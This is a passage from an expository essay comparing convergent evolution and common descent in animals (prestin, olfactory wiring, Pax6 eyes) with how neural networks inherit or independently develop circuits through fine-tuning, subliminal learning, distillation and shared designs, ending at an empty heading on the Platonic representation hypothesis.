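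In 2010 two research groups compared the prestin of bats and whales. The Scientist's *Sonar links bats and whales* reports that one group sequenced the gene in sperm whales, four dolphin species and baleen whales, which do not echolocate, and compared it with the gene in 18 bat species. *Genome-Wide Screens for Molecular Convergent Evolution in Mammals* (Lee and Hiller, 2017) describes how a family tree built from the protein sequence wrongly put dolphins next to echolocating bats. DNA specifies each amino acid (the building blocks of proteins) with three letters, and a change in the third usually leaves the amino acid the same. A tree built from the third letters alone grouped the animals correctly. The false grouping therefore came from changes in the protein itself.

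Dolphins and echolocating bats share several of these changes. At positions 7 and 384, for example, both have the amino acid threonine where their ancestors had a different one. Liu and colleagues tested both changes in the laboratory in 2014 and found that they alter how prestin responds to voltage, which fits a role in high-frequency hearing.

The laboratory test is important because identical changes are common by chance. In 2013 Parker and colleagues searched 2,326 proteins in 22 mammals and reported signs of convergence between echolocators in 117 of the proteins. Thomas and Hahn found in 2015 that only 19 of those 117 had any identical changes in the echolocating lineages. In a different set of 6,400 proteins, they found identical changes between a bat and a dolphin in 1,372 proteins, but between the bat and a cow, which does not echolocate, in 1,951. Lee and Hiller then searched 14,407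 proteins in 31 mammals and found at least one identical change between some pair of lineages in 13,330 of the proteins.

Lee and Hiller therefore adopt four criteria that Zhang proposed in 2006. The changes must have occurred in independent lineages, a common selective pressure must have driven them, the protein's function must have converged, and the identical changes must have caused that convergence. Few reported cases satisfy all four, but prestin does. It also ranks near the top in *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast reveals the shared genetic basis*, a newer search of 14,509 proteins that uses a different statistical method.

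Prestin is a clear counterexample to the claim that convergence never extends to mechanism. But bats and dolphins both inherited prestin and outer hair cells from earlier mammals, and the same protein then changed in each lineage. This is parallelism by the definitions used for sticklebacks. A lineage without outer hair cells could not have improved its hearing this way.

Even an identical mutation may have different effects in two animals. One substitution in the digestive enzyme RNase1 makes it more active in cows, but when researchers introduced the same substitution into a leaf-eating monkey's RNase1, activity fell. A mutation's effect depends on the rest of the protein, which will differ more the longer two lineages have been apart. Distant relatives are therefore less likely to evolve the same molecular solution, even if they face the same problem.

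### Smell in flies, mice and artificial networks

The olfactory systems of flies and mice are an example with much less shared inheritance. They use odour receptors from different gene families and develop in different ways, yet they have much the same wiring plan. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning* that the two systems arose by convergent evolution.

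In both animals, each sensory neuron makes only one type of odour receptor, out of about 50 types in the fly and 1,000 in the mouse. Neurons with the same receptor send their signals to the same small cluster of connections, called a glomerulus. Other neurons then carry the signals to a much larger population of cells, the expansion layer, where each cell receives input from a small share of the glomeruli, in no apparent pattern. In the fly, these cells are called Kenyon cells, and each receives input from about 4 to 10 glomeruli. Their counterparts in the mouse each receive input from about 40 to 100 and, unlike Kenyon cells, also excite one another.

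Wang and colleagues tested whether the task alone could produce this plan in an artificial network, which has no genes or embryonic development. The fly suited this test because researchers have mapped its neural connections. Comparing activity patterns would have given weaker evidence because, as Wang says in MIT's *Artificial networks learn to smell like the brain*, networks with different structures could generate similar results.

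The network had to sort odours into 100 classes. Each odour was a list of 50 numbers, one for the activity of each receptor type. Two prototype odours defined each class, and every other odour belonged to the class of its nearest prototype. The researchers trained the network on a million random odours and tested it on 8,192 new ones.

The network had 500 sensory neurons, 50 projection neurons (the cells that carry signals onwards from the glomeruli), 2,500 Kenyon cells and 100 outputs. At first every sensory neuron had all 50 receptors, and every cell had connections of random strength to all the cells in the next layer. Training by gradient descent changed this drastically:

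| Property | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Receptor types per sensory neuron | 50 | 1 |
| Sensory neurons feeding each projection neuron | 500 | About 10, all with the same receptor |
| Projection neurons feeding each Kenyon cell | 50 | About 3 to 7 |

In the fly's wiring diagram, each Kenyon cell receives input from about 6 projection neurons on average. In the trained network, as in the fly, the researchers found no structure in the selection of projection neurons that connect to each Kenyon cell. The trained network classified about 75% of the new odours correctly, compared with 1% for guessing.

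To measure how closely the connections resembled glomeruli, Wang and colleagues compared the strongest input that a projection neuron received from any receptor type, $w_1$, with the second strongest, $w_2$:

$$G=\frac{w_1-w_2}{w_1+w_2}$$

A projection neuron that responds to a single receptor type scores 1, and one that responds equally to two types scores 0. The average score rose from nearly 0 to nearly 1 during training.

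However, the researchers had chosen the number of layers and the number of cells in each to match the fly. To test how much this mattered, they trained another network that reused a single pool of 2,500 neurons at three successive steps, so that training could determine how many neurons were active at each step. At the first step, 500 neurons received the odour. Only about 50 were strongly active at the second step and nearly all at the third, so the network had compressed the signal and then expanded it without fixed layer sizes. It was slightly less accurate than the layered network, at 67%. When the researchers allowed a fourth step, the network merely copied the compressed signal once more before expanding it.

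The researchers had also required all connections between these layers to be excitatory, so a cell could increase the next cell's activity but not decrease it. When they lifted this requirement for the connections to the projection neurons, the network remained as accurate, but the glomeruli did not form.

Wang and colleagues explain this by the benefit of keeping the signals of different projection neurons uncorrelated. Suppose that two receptors have uncorrelated activities $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and that two projection neurons mix them:

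$$y_1=x_1+a\,x_2,\qquad y_2=b\,x_1+x_2,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(y_1,y_2)=(a+b)\,\sigma^2$$

If the connections are excitatory, $a$ and $b$ cannot be negative, so the covariance is zero only when both are zero and each neuron responds to one receptor. If negative values are allowed, many other mixtures also give zero covariance, such as $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$.

*Evolving the olfactory system* concludes that convergent evolution reflects an underlying logic rather than shared principles of development. The experiment supports this for the compression and expansion of the signal. For glomeruli, the logic depends on excitatory connections as well as the task, and flies and mice both have such connections at these stages.

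The experiment also shows how hard it is to predict the details in another species. Wang and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of receptor types, $N$, and measured the average number of inputs per Kenyon cell, $K$. They did this for the original task and for a version in which the network had to keep learning new classes:

$$K\approx 0.37\,N^{0.82}\ \text{(fixed classes)},\qquad K\approx 2.84\,N^{0.12}\ \text{(new classes)}$$

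For a fly, which has 50 receptor types, networks trained on either task had about 5 to 7 inputs per cell. For a mouse, which has 1,000, the first formula gives 106 inputs per cell, close to the measured range of 40 to 100, and the second gives about 7, which is far too low. A researcher with only fly data could not have known which formula to use for the mouse, although a mouse plainly has to learn new smells. Wang and colleagues caution that they tried only one way of adding continued learning.

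### Inherited parts in separately evolved eyes

Flies and mice also share an important gene for building eyes, *Pax6*. In 1995 Halder, Callaerts and Gehring activated the mouse version of this gene in parts of fly larvae that normally become legs, wings or antennae, and the adult flies had extra eyes on those body parts. Biologists use the term **deep homology** for cases like this, in which structures that evolved separately develop with the help of genes inherited from a distant common ancestor.

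Stephen Jay Gould, the palaeontologist, thought that *Pax6* undermined the case that eyes evolved independently in different groups. Powell and Mariscal disagree. The common ancestor probably had *Pax6* and both of the main types of light-sensitive cell, but no complex eye. The gene also starts the construction of an eye without determining what kind it will be or the features that make two eyes similar, such as the arrangement of lens and retina. In the experiment with flies, for example, the mouse gene produced the compound eyes of a fly.

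Prestin and *Pitx1* in sticklebacks are different, because the inherited part is the one that changed. Powell and Mariscal suggest judging independence by how specifically the inherited machinery causes the similarity, and they admit that biologists have not settled what counts as the same machinery. *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution* (2012) argues that attempts to draw a sharp line between convergence and parallelism have failed, and that biologists should accept grey areas.

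Homology and convergence can therefore justify different predictions about the same organ:

| Level of the eye | Why vertebrates and cephalopods agree or differ |
|---|---|
| Opsins, the light-sensitive proteins | They agree because both groups inherited them |
| *Pax6* | They agree because both groups inherited it |
| Lens in front of a retina | They agree because both groups evolved it separately |
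| Direction of the receptor cells | They differ, and optics permits either direction |

A biologist who expects opsins in an animal with eyes that no one has studied relies mainly on common descent. To predict a lens, the biologist would have to know that the animal needs sharp images and that its lineage could evolve a camera eye rather than a compound one.

### Contingency

In his thought experiment of "replaying the tape of life", Gould argued that small early differences in evolution would have led to entirely different animals. The philosopher John Beatty made a more general claim in 1995, which he called the evolutionary contingency thesis. According to Beatty, any generalization about living things either follows from mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes an outcome of evolution that could have been different. Even under the same selection pressure, two populations may end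 up with different traits, for instance because mutations arise in a different order.

If Beatty is right, a pattern found in every species examined so far may fail in the next one because that species has a different history. Although physics guarantees that a lens bends light, an animal that would benefit from a lens may not have one.

Powell and Mariscal argue that convergence is a weaker reply to contingency than it seems, because many cases of separate lineages evolving similar traits do not count against Gould. On several Caribbean islands, *Anolis* lizards separately evolved similar forms for living in similar places, such as different parts of trees. Beatty took this as evidence against Gould, but Powell and Mariscal disagree because all the lizards began with nearly the same body and the same way of developing. They call such cases "Gouldian repetitions", since Gould himself expected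 lineages with the same inherited constraints to evolve in similar ways.

The number of repetitions is a poor measure for the same reason. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but every case depended on ants having evolved first. A few repetitions among very different organisms are better evidence that an outcome does not depend on a particular history.

Powell and Mariscal propose three questions about any repeated trait: how specific the similarity is, how independent its origins were, and how common its required conditions are. Image-forming eyes do well on all three, since camera eyes are quite specific, evolved in very different groups, and require little more than light and suitable cells. Powell developed this approach in his 2020 book *Contingency and Convergence*, which partly defends Gould but argues that the evolution of minds may be an important exception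 to contingency.

The more vaguely a trait is described, the more often it will seem to have evolved, which Currie calls the grain problem. George McGhee, who has compiled many examples of convergence, counts carrion beetles and hyenas as ecological equivalents because both eat dead animals. But knowing how a beetle finds and eats a carcass is little help in understanding a hyena.

Gouldian repetitions still support more modest predictions. They provide very strong evidence about what will happen to sticklebacks in another northern lake, but little about octopuses or life on other planets. Powell and Mariscal accept that such regularities extend to other species to the extent that those species share the inherited machinery.

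### Counting the solutions

A simple calculation shows when agreement between separate lineages is likely. Suppose that a problem has several workable solutions, and that a lineage reaches the first with probability $p_1$, the second with probability $p_2$, and so on. Two independent lineages both reach solution $i$ with probability $p_i^2$, so the probability that they agree on some solution is

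$$P(\text{agree})=p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots=\sum_i p_i^2$$

If four solutions are equally likely, the probability that two independent lineages reach the same one is $4\times 0.25^2=0.25$. With two solutions that have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it is $0.81+0.01=0.82$. The number of solutions matters less than how evenly the lineages spread over them. If one solution has probability 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, two lineages will still reach the same solution 81% of the time.

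The grain problem is that the probability of two lineages agreeing depends on what counts as one solution. If we group the four equally likely solutions into two pairs and count lineages as agreeing when they fall into the same pair, the probability doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. If a single description covers all four, agreement is certain but uninformative.

Both lineages must also have the same chances of reaching each solution. If their development or starting points differ, the second lineage has its own probabilities $q_i$, and the probability of agreement becomes $\sum_i p_i q_i$. For example, if the first lineage has probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 but the second has 0.1 and 0.9, they agree only 18% of the time. Two lineages can therefore face the same problem, with the same workable solutions, and still rarely agree because one can hardly reach the solution that the other usually reaches. Marsupials,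 for instance, may be unlikely to evolve skulls like those of cats.

In practice, we don't know these probabilities. If we did, examining one lineage would tell us nothing about a second, independent one. Because we don't, the lineages we examine are informative, since repeated agreement among them suggests that one solution dominates. Suppose we consider it equally likely that there are four equally probable solutions or that there are two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. We then examine some independent lineages and find that they all use the same solution.

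| Lineages examined, all in agreement | Probability that the split is 0.9 and 0.1 | Probability that the next lineage agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 77% | 74% |
| 3 | 92% | 85% |

One lineage is weak evidence, and three are fairly strong evidence if researchers select them without knowing whether they will agree. If researchers collect only examples of convergence, the apparent rate of agreement will be 100% whatever the true probabilities are. Powell and Mariscal raise a similar concern, because lineages in similar conditions often fail to converge.

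A study of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, avoided this problem. According to Lee and Hiller, it compared 56 pairs of birds from high and low altitudes, chosen for where they live rather than for their mutations. Some high-altitude lineages had acquired identical changes that help the protein bind oxygen, but others achieved the same effect through changes at different positions. So the function converged more reliably than the molecular details.

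Proteins differ in how many solutions they allow. In primates, just three amino acid changes seem to account for certain shifts in colour vision. Some possible solutions are also hard to reach. Five mutations together give bacteria strong resistance to certain antibiotics. They could arise in 120 orders, but in many of these some step fails to increase resistance. Natural selection is unlikely to favour those orders, so it can narrow the choice even where several routes lead to a good result.

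The calculation also requires independent lineages. Suppose that there is a probability $c$ that the second lineage simply inherited its solution from the same source as the first. Then

$$P(\text{agree})=c+(1-c)\sum_i p_i^2$$

With four equal solutions and $c=0.8$, two lineages agree 85% of the time, slightly more often than independent lineages do when one solution has a probability of 0.9. We cannot tell the two situations apart from agreement alone, but they lead to different predictions. If the lineages inherited the solution, a third with the same ancestor will probably have it too, but an unrelated lineage will have it with a probability of only one in four.

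The sticklebacks all inherited the same starting point but lost their spines separately, so each lake is still a separate trial for predicting what other sticklebacks will do. The lakes are a poor basis for predicting what a fish that builds its spines in some other way will do.

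## What neural networks inherit from one another

A language model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it inherits nothing that earlier models learned. But developers also modify copies of trained networks, and such a copy has an ancestor in nearly the biological sense. It can inherit a circuit from that ancestor, whereas networks trained from scratch can only share a design that makes the same circuit likely to form again.

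### Copied weights

Besides fine-tuning a copy of a network, developers can prune it by removing connections that contribute little. They can also merge several networks, usually fine-tuned copies of one original, by averaging their weights. The argument from common descent requires that the ancestor had the mechanism. Researchers can check this by running the ancestral network and examining it, which biologists cannot do with the common ancestor of flies and mice.

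Copying also makes it easy to match parts. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so L21H3 is head 3 in layer 21. In a fine-tuned copy, L21H3 descends directly from L21H3 in the original. Labels can't be used to match heads this way across separately trained networks. Trott points out that even if two networks have the same architecture and training data, the job a head does in one could just as well be done by a different head in the same layer of the other. Averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually ruins their performance because it mixes heads that do unrelated things.

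What remains uncertain is the loss rate, or how readily further training destroys or replaces an inherited circuit.

### Circuits after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, a task in which a model reads which of seven boxes holds which object and must then name the object in one of them. To find the circuit in Meta's Llama-7B, they replaced the signal between two attention heads with the signal from a scrambled version of the task and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. After they dropped heads that contributed almost nothing, 72 remained.

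These heads form four groups. The first gathers information at the earlier mention of the box. The second copies that information to where the question names the box, the third moves it to the end of the text, and the fourth uses it to attend to the right object. The heads pass along the object's position in the text, rather than the name of the box or the object itself.

The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B by replacing the output of each remaining head with its average. They defined faithfulness as the accuracy of the circuit alone divided by the accuracy of the whole model. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.14.

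| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing further | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small addition to each weight matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. The circuit survived about equally well in Goat, which was fine-tuned with LoRA, and FLoat, which was fine-tuned without it, so its survival doesn't depend on LoRA. Randomly chosen sets with the same number of heads had almost zero accuracy.

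In both arithmetic models, the inherited heads alone did better than the entire original Llama-7B. When Prakash and colleagues searched these two models for circuits from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original 72. They could also improve Llama-7B by copying activations from the fine-tuned circuits into it, which would be unlikely to work if fine-tuning had changed what the heads' signals mean.

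Llama-7B could already track entities fairly well, so there was little need for fine-tuning to replace the circuit. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose mathematical tasks that the original models did badly, such as continuing a number sequence or finding a least common multiple. At each stage of fine-tuning, they ranked the connections between components by their influence on the answer and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then calculated the average number of nodes and connections that changed between stages, each as a percentage of the number in the initial circuit. This percentage was two to three times as high for connections as for nodes. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, while the early layers stayed nearly the same.

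Wang and colleagues present this as a contrast with Prakash and colleagues, but part of the contrast comes from how change is measured. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does, so connections will usually change more than nodes. The initial circuits also came from models that mostly gave wrong answers, so there was less of a mechanism to inherit. Still, the result resembles the two sea slugs, which kept the same neurons but with different wiring.

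Smaller units appear to survive fine-tuning less well. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks in two models, both before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests). Only 17 to 58 of the 200 neurons were selected both times, although both selections were concentrated in similar layers. The paper concludes that fine-tuning replaces the circuit, which seems too strong. Each layer has thousands of neurons, so two random selections of 200 from the last few layers would share only a handful. A neuron that drops from 190th to 210th place also counts as lost, even if its function has barely changed.

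*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull a model's estimate towards it. The circuits of original and instruction-tuned models shared many of their top connections, only slightly fewer than the circuits for high and low anchors shared within a single model. Instruction tuning therefore changed the circuit about as much as a small change of task did.

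Pruning can leave an even closer match. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) removed connections from models and trained them further so that a chosen behaviour, such as grammatical agreement or induction, depended on a small circuit. In the median case, every connection in this small circuit was already in the original model's circuit, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size. The pruned circuit also gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. The weights of the surviving connections had changed, so the overlap alone doesn't prove that these connections still compute the same thing.

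Someone who knows the circuit in a model can therefore expect a fine-tuned copy to use many of the same heads. Expecting the same connections would be riskier, and expecting the same individual neurons would be even riskier.

### Subliminal learning

Networks with a common ancestor may also share details that serve no purpose. The evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loves owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the outputs made up entirely of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal.

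The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the teacher and student were both copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the teacher had a preference for cats. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, up from 3.1%. A control student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers chose them in 2.9%.

Cloud and colleagues thought models had to share a base for a preference to pass between them. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

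A simpler experiment shows why a shared starting point could matter. Cloud and colleagues gave a small network ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no meaning. Training the teacher to recognize digits also changed its extra outputs, because they depend on the same earlier layers. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, and never saw a digit.

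In Li and colleagues' version, a student with the same initial weights as the teacher classified 75.16% of digits correctly, compared with 9.52%, about chance, for a student with different initial weights.

Li and colleagues explain this by looking at how the student's weights move. Let $\theta_0$ be the common initial weights and $\theta_T$ the teacher's weights after training, and let $G$ contain the derivatives of the extra outputs with respect to the weights. If teacher and student are close enough for a linear approximation, the student's first training step is

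$$\Delta\theta_S\approx\eta\,G\,G^{\top}(\theta_T-\theta_0)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To see whether this step goes in the direction the teacher took, we can multiply the two:

$$(\theta_T-\theta_0)^{\top}\Delta\theta_S\approx\eta\,\lVert G^{\top}(\theta_T-\theta_0)\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so whatever inputs the student receives, it moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. The approximation does not hold for two networks with different random initial weights, because they start too far apart.

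Later tests, however, found that subliminal learning does not strictly require shared initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separately varied the initial weights and the order of the training data in small Pythia models. They counted a student as a success if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

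| What teacher and student had in common | Successful students | Median gain among successes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

So some of the preference passes even between models with different initial weights, but much less of it. The gains in the table exclude unsuccessful students, and in Pythia the strongest transfers between different models often followed training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. Initial weights mattered less in OLMo, another family of open models. There the median gain was 9.6 points within the same model, 3.4 between models that shared only the corpus and 2.1 between models that shared only the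 initial weights.

Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the list includes the probabilities of animal names, which any model with a compatible vocabulary can learn from. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one after the researchers removed the animal names.

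Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats shifts a teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift because it makes the teacher's numbers easier to predict. The same direction has other effects in an unrelated model. Directions taken from an OLMo model made a Qwen model's biased number lists harder to predict, whereas directions from two OLMo models in the same family made each other's lists easier to predict.

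*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues more generally that teacher and student must share the internal structures that link a preference to a pattern of numbers. If training on similar data doesn't produce those structures, the networks need the same starting point to share them. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that training does produce a few of them.

A failed transfer is weak evidence about whether two models are related. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no effect in Llama 3.1, even between copies of the same model, and none in Qwen when they fine-tuned all the weights. They concluded that LoRA causes the effect. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that training settings explain much of the difference in results. After training on the same 25,800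 number lists, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student only 3%, but full fine-tuning also produced the effect with far more data.

None of these experiments looked for a particular circuit. They are closer to the comparison of fly and mouse PER, where similarities not required for function were evidence of common descent.

### Distillation

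Subliminal learning is an unusual result of distillation, a common way of training a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ for each possible next token $v$ with its own probabilities $p_S$, often by minimizing

$$D(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

The distillation loss is zero when the student's output probabilities equal the teacher's, and it does not depend on how the teacher computed them. Distillation therefore counts as task demand rather than inheritance, because it changes what training rewards and the student still has to learn its own mechanism.

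*Distilled Circuits* (2025) points to evidence that a student may reproduce its teacher's predictions while relying on different mechanisms. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) tries to prevent this by also training the student to make selected components behave like the teacher's. Students trained this way performed better than those that learned from outputs alone, and their mechanisms were more like the teacher's. Developers who want a student to have the same circuit as its teacher apparently have reason to train for it explicitly.

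If teacher and student are copies of the same model, as in most experiments on subliminal learning, they have homologous circuits before distillation begins. If they are not copies, a circuit found in both is no more homologous than one found in two models trained on the same books. Feng and colleagues note that language models now write and filter training data for other models. Two companies' models may therefore resemble each other because both learned from a third model's outputs.

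### Different seeds, same design

Two Pythia models with different seeds share only a design, and each forms induction heads during its own training. Neither model inherited these heads from an earlier network, so strictly speaking, the heads are not homologous. Parallelism is the closer comparison, because each network developed the circuit separately from the same starting resources.

Even if two networks started from identical weights, their induction circuits would not be homologous, because their common ancestor is an untrained network that contains no induction circuit. The shared start may still push both towards the same details, as it seems to have done in Tang and colleagues' Pythia experiments. Copies of a partly trained network, however, would inherit any circuits that had already formed. In Pythia, heads that attend to the previous token tend to appear at around 1,000 steps,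 so two copies that separate at step 5,000 would both have them from the start. If the copies separated at step 100, each would have to develop its own.

Researchers cannot always rely on a release's description to tell whether models share initial weights. Tang and colleagues found that some Pythia models, released as having different initial weights, had started from the same ones, so the team had to train new models for its comparison.

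Neural network designs also have ancestors, but this shared descent makes only the architectures homologous. Developers copy an architecture, change a few details and reuse much of an earlier corpus, and nearly all current language models descend in this way from the transformer of 2017. GPT-2 and Llama both have attention heads because their developers copied the idea from a common source, but each network learned separately how to use them. Similarly, bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings.

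A defender of homology could reply that a foal doesn't receive its mother's legs either. It receives her genes and grows its own legs. If a network's design corresponds to the genes and its training to growth, induction heads would seem to be homologous even though they form anew in each network.

The problem with this reply is that offspring also inherit variations. If a mare has short legs because of a mutation, her foal may have them too. But if one network happens, because of its random seed, to perform induction with the position-based algorithm that Elhage and colleagues mention, another network with the same design and a different seed does not inherit that variation. Only peculiarities that come from the design recur reliably, such as the inability of one-layer models to form the usual induction circuit. The reply has some force for these peculiarities, but they are properties of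 the design rather than of anything a network learned.

### Family trees of models

Developers don't always disclose which model they started from, so researchers have tried to reconstruct how models are related. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrows methods from evolutionary biology to infer family trees from models' outputs, treating prompts as genes and the models' continuations as variants of those genes. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a tree of 305 models from a numerical profile of each one's behaviour. It uses neighbour-joining, a method from biology that looks for the tree with the least total change along its branches. The tree grouped models from the same series, such as Qwen3 or Llama 3.

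These trees can reveal undocumented connections, but they don't distinguish between kinds of connection. A model and its fine-tuned copy behave alike because they share weights. Two separately trained models of different sizes may behave alike because one company trained both on similar data. Distillation can also make unrelated models similar. Biologists had the same problem with the protein prestin, when a tree built from its sequence wrongly grouped dolphins with echolocating bats.

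The method also joins all the models to a single root, even if some have no trained ancestor in common. In that case, the root represents no network that ever existed. The tree also misrepresents merged models, because it can show only one of their several parents. When the weights are public, comparing them directly gives better evidence of copying, since fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values.

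Kist proposes using homology, analogy and convergent evolution to compare architectures systematically. He separates structural similarity, which concerns how a network's operations connect before training, from functional similarity, which concerns its outputs or internal representations. This would separate a design's lineage from what networks learn. Structurally similar networks are not necessarily homologous, because two engineers may invent the same arrangement independently. But papers and published code often record who copied what, at least for architectures.

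### How many independent models?

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a survey of marriage customs in more than 300 societies. He found correlations between customs and argued from them that some customs had led to others. Francis Galton objected that many of the societies might have copied their customs from a common source, in which case they were not independent observations. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

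The biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1985 how badly the same mistake can mislead studies of species. Suppose two groups of 20 closely related species descend from different ancestors, one large with a long tail and the other small with a short tail. A plot of all 40 species will show a strong correlation between body size and tail length, although it may reflect only one difference between the two ancestors. Felsenstein's remedy was to compare the differences between related species or groups, since those differences arose after the lineages split.

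A survey of 20 fine-tuned Llamas and 20 fine-tuned Qwens would have the same flaw, because any two traits that differ between the original Llama and Qwen would seem correlated across the 40 models.

Models that share only a design are less closely tied, but they are not fully independent either. Trott found that the development of previous-token attention was most similar between seeds of the same architecture. To see what such similarity costs, suppose that we want to estimate how common a circuit is, and that the average correlation between any two of our $n$ models is $r$. If each observation has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

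$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

With independent models it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated models are therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Twenty models with a correlation of $r=0.5$ count as about 1.9 independent models. The 34 transformers that Olsson and colleagues compared would also count as about 1.9 at this correlation, and adding more models could not raise the figure above $1/r=2$.

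The value of 0.5 is an assumption. It is roughly the correlation between two models of the same randomly chosen design if half of all designs produce the circuit in 85% of seeds and the other half in 15%, which gives 0.49. Measuring the real value would require testing several seeds of each of many designs.

The penalty applies only to conclusions about other designs. For estimating how often new Pythia seeds will contain the circuit, twenty existing seeds are twenty separate trials. To learn about language models in general, it is better to spread the same effort over more designs. If models of the same design have a correlation of 0.5 and models of different designs have none, twenty models are worth the following:

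| Designs | Seeds per design | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

Different designs are seldom fully independent. The three models in Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning study came from separate series, Pythia, GPT-Neo and OPT. But Pythia and GPT-Neo were both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and OPT was trained on part of it.

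## Whether demanding tasks and large networks force a common solution

Separately trained networks might still develop the same circuit if hardly any other circuit would work. In 2024 the philosopher Rosa Cao and the computational neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed the **contravariance principle**: harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that both solve a hard task will probably be similar. They wanted to explain why, for instance, networks trained to recognize objects develop activity resembling that of animal brains. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) describes the original principle as informal because it did not define mathematically how hard a task is or how many solutions it has.

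### The contravariance principle

Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A network solves a task only if it meets all of the task's demands.
2. Harder tasks make more demands, so fewer networks of a given size meet them all.
3. The fewer networks solve a task, the more alike they are.
4. Therefore two networks that solve a hard task are probably alike.

Step 2 holds when the harder task contains the easier one. Every network that can translate from both French and German can translate from French, so adding German can only shrink the set of solutions. To compare unrelated tasks, such as translation and chess, we would first need a common scale of difficulty.

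Step 3 is weaker, because a set can shrink without becoming more uniform. Suppose that 90 of 100 workable networks use one mechanism and 10 use another. By the sum-of-squares calculation for separate lineages, two networks picked at random use the same mechanism 82% of the time. If a further demand rules out 85 of the 90 and 5 of the 10, five of each remain, and the figure falls to 50%. The argument also treats all solutions as equally likely, although training may reach some far more often than others.

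Neuroscientists have studied how solutions vary among recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own activity back in as input. The 2021 paper *Charting and navigating the space of solutions* examined networks that had learned the same task but behaved differently in new conditions, and traced these differences to a few distinct mechanisms. It also argued that researchers who compare networks rarely define "solution".

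A single task can also constrain some parts of a network more than others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the group of neurons that produced one rhythm stayed largely independent of the others in every training run, while the relations between the neurons producing the other rhythms depended on the initial weights. The paper suggests that the task constrained the first rhythm more tightly, as contravariance would predict.

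In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks. According to Yamins and Nayebi's summary, harder tasks made the networks' activity over time more alike but their weights less alike. Whether hard tasks lead to a common solution therefore depends on whether we compare the networks' activity or their weights.

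### The Platonic representation hypothesis

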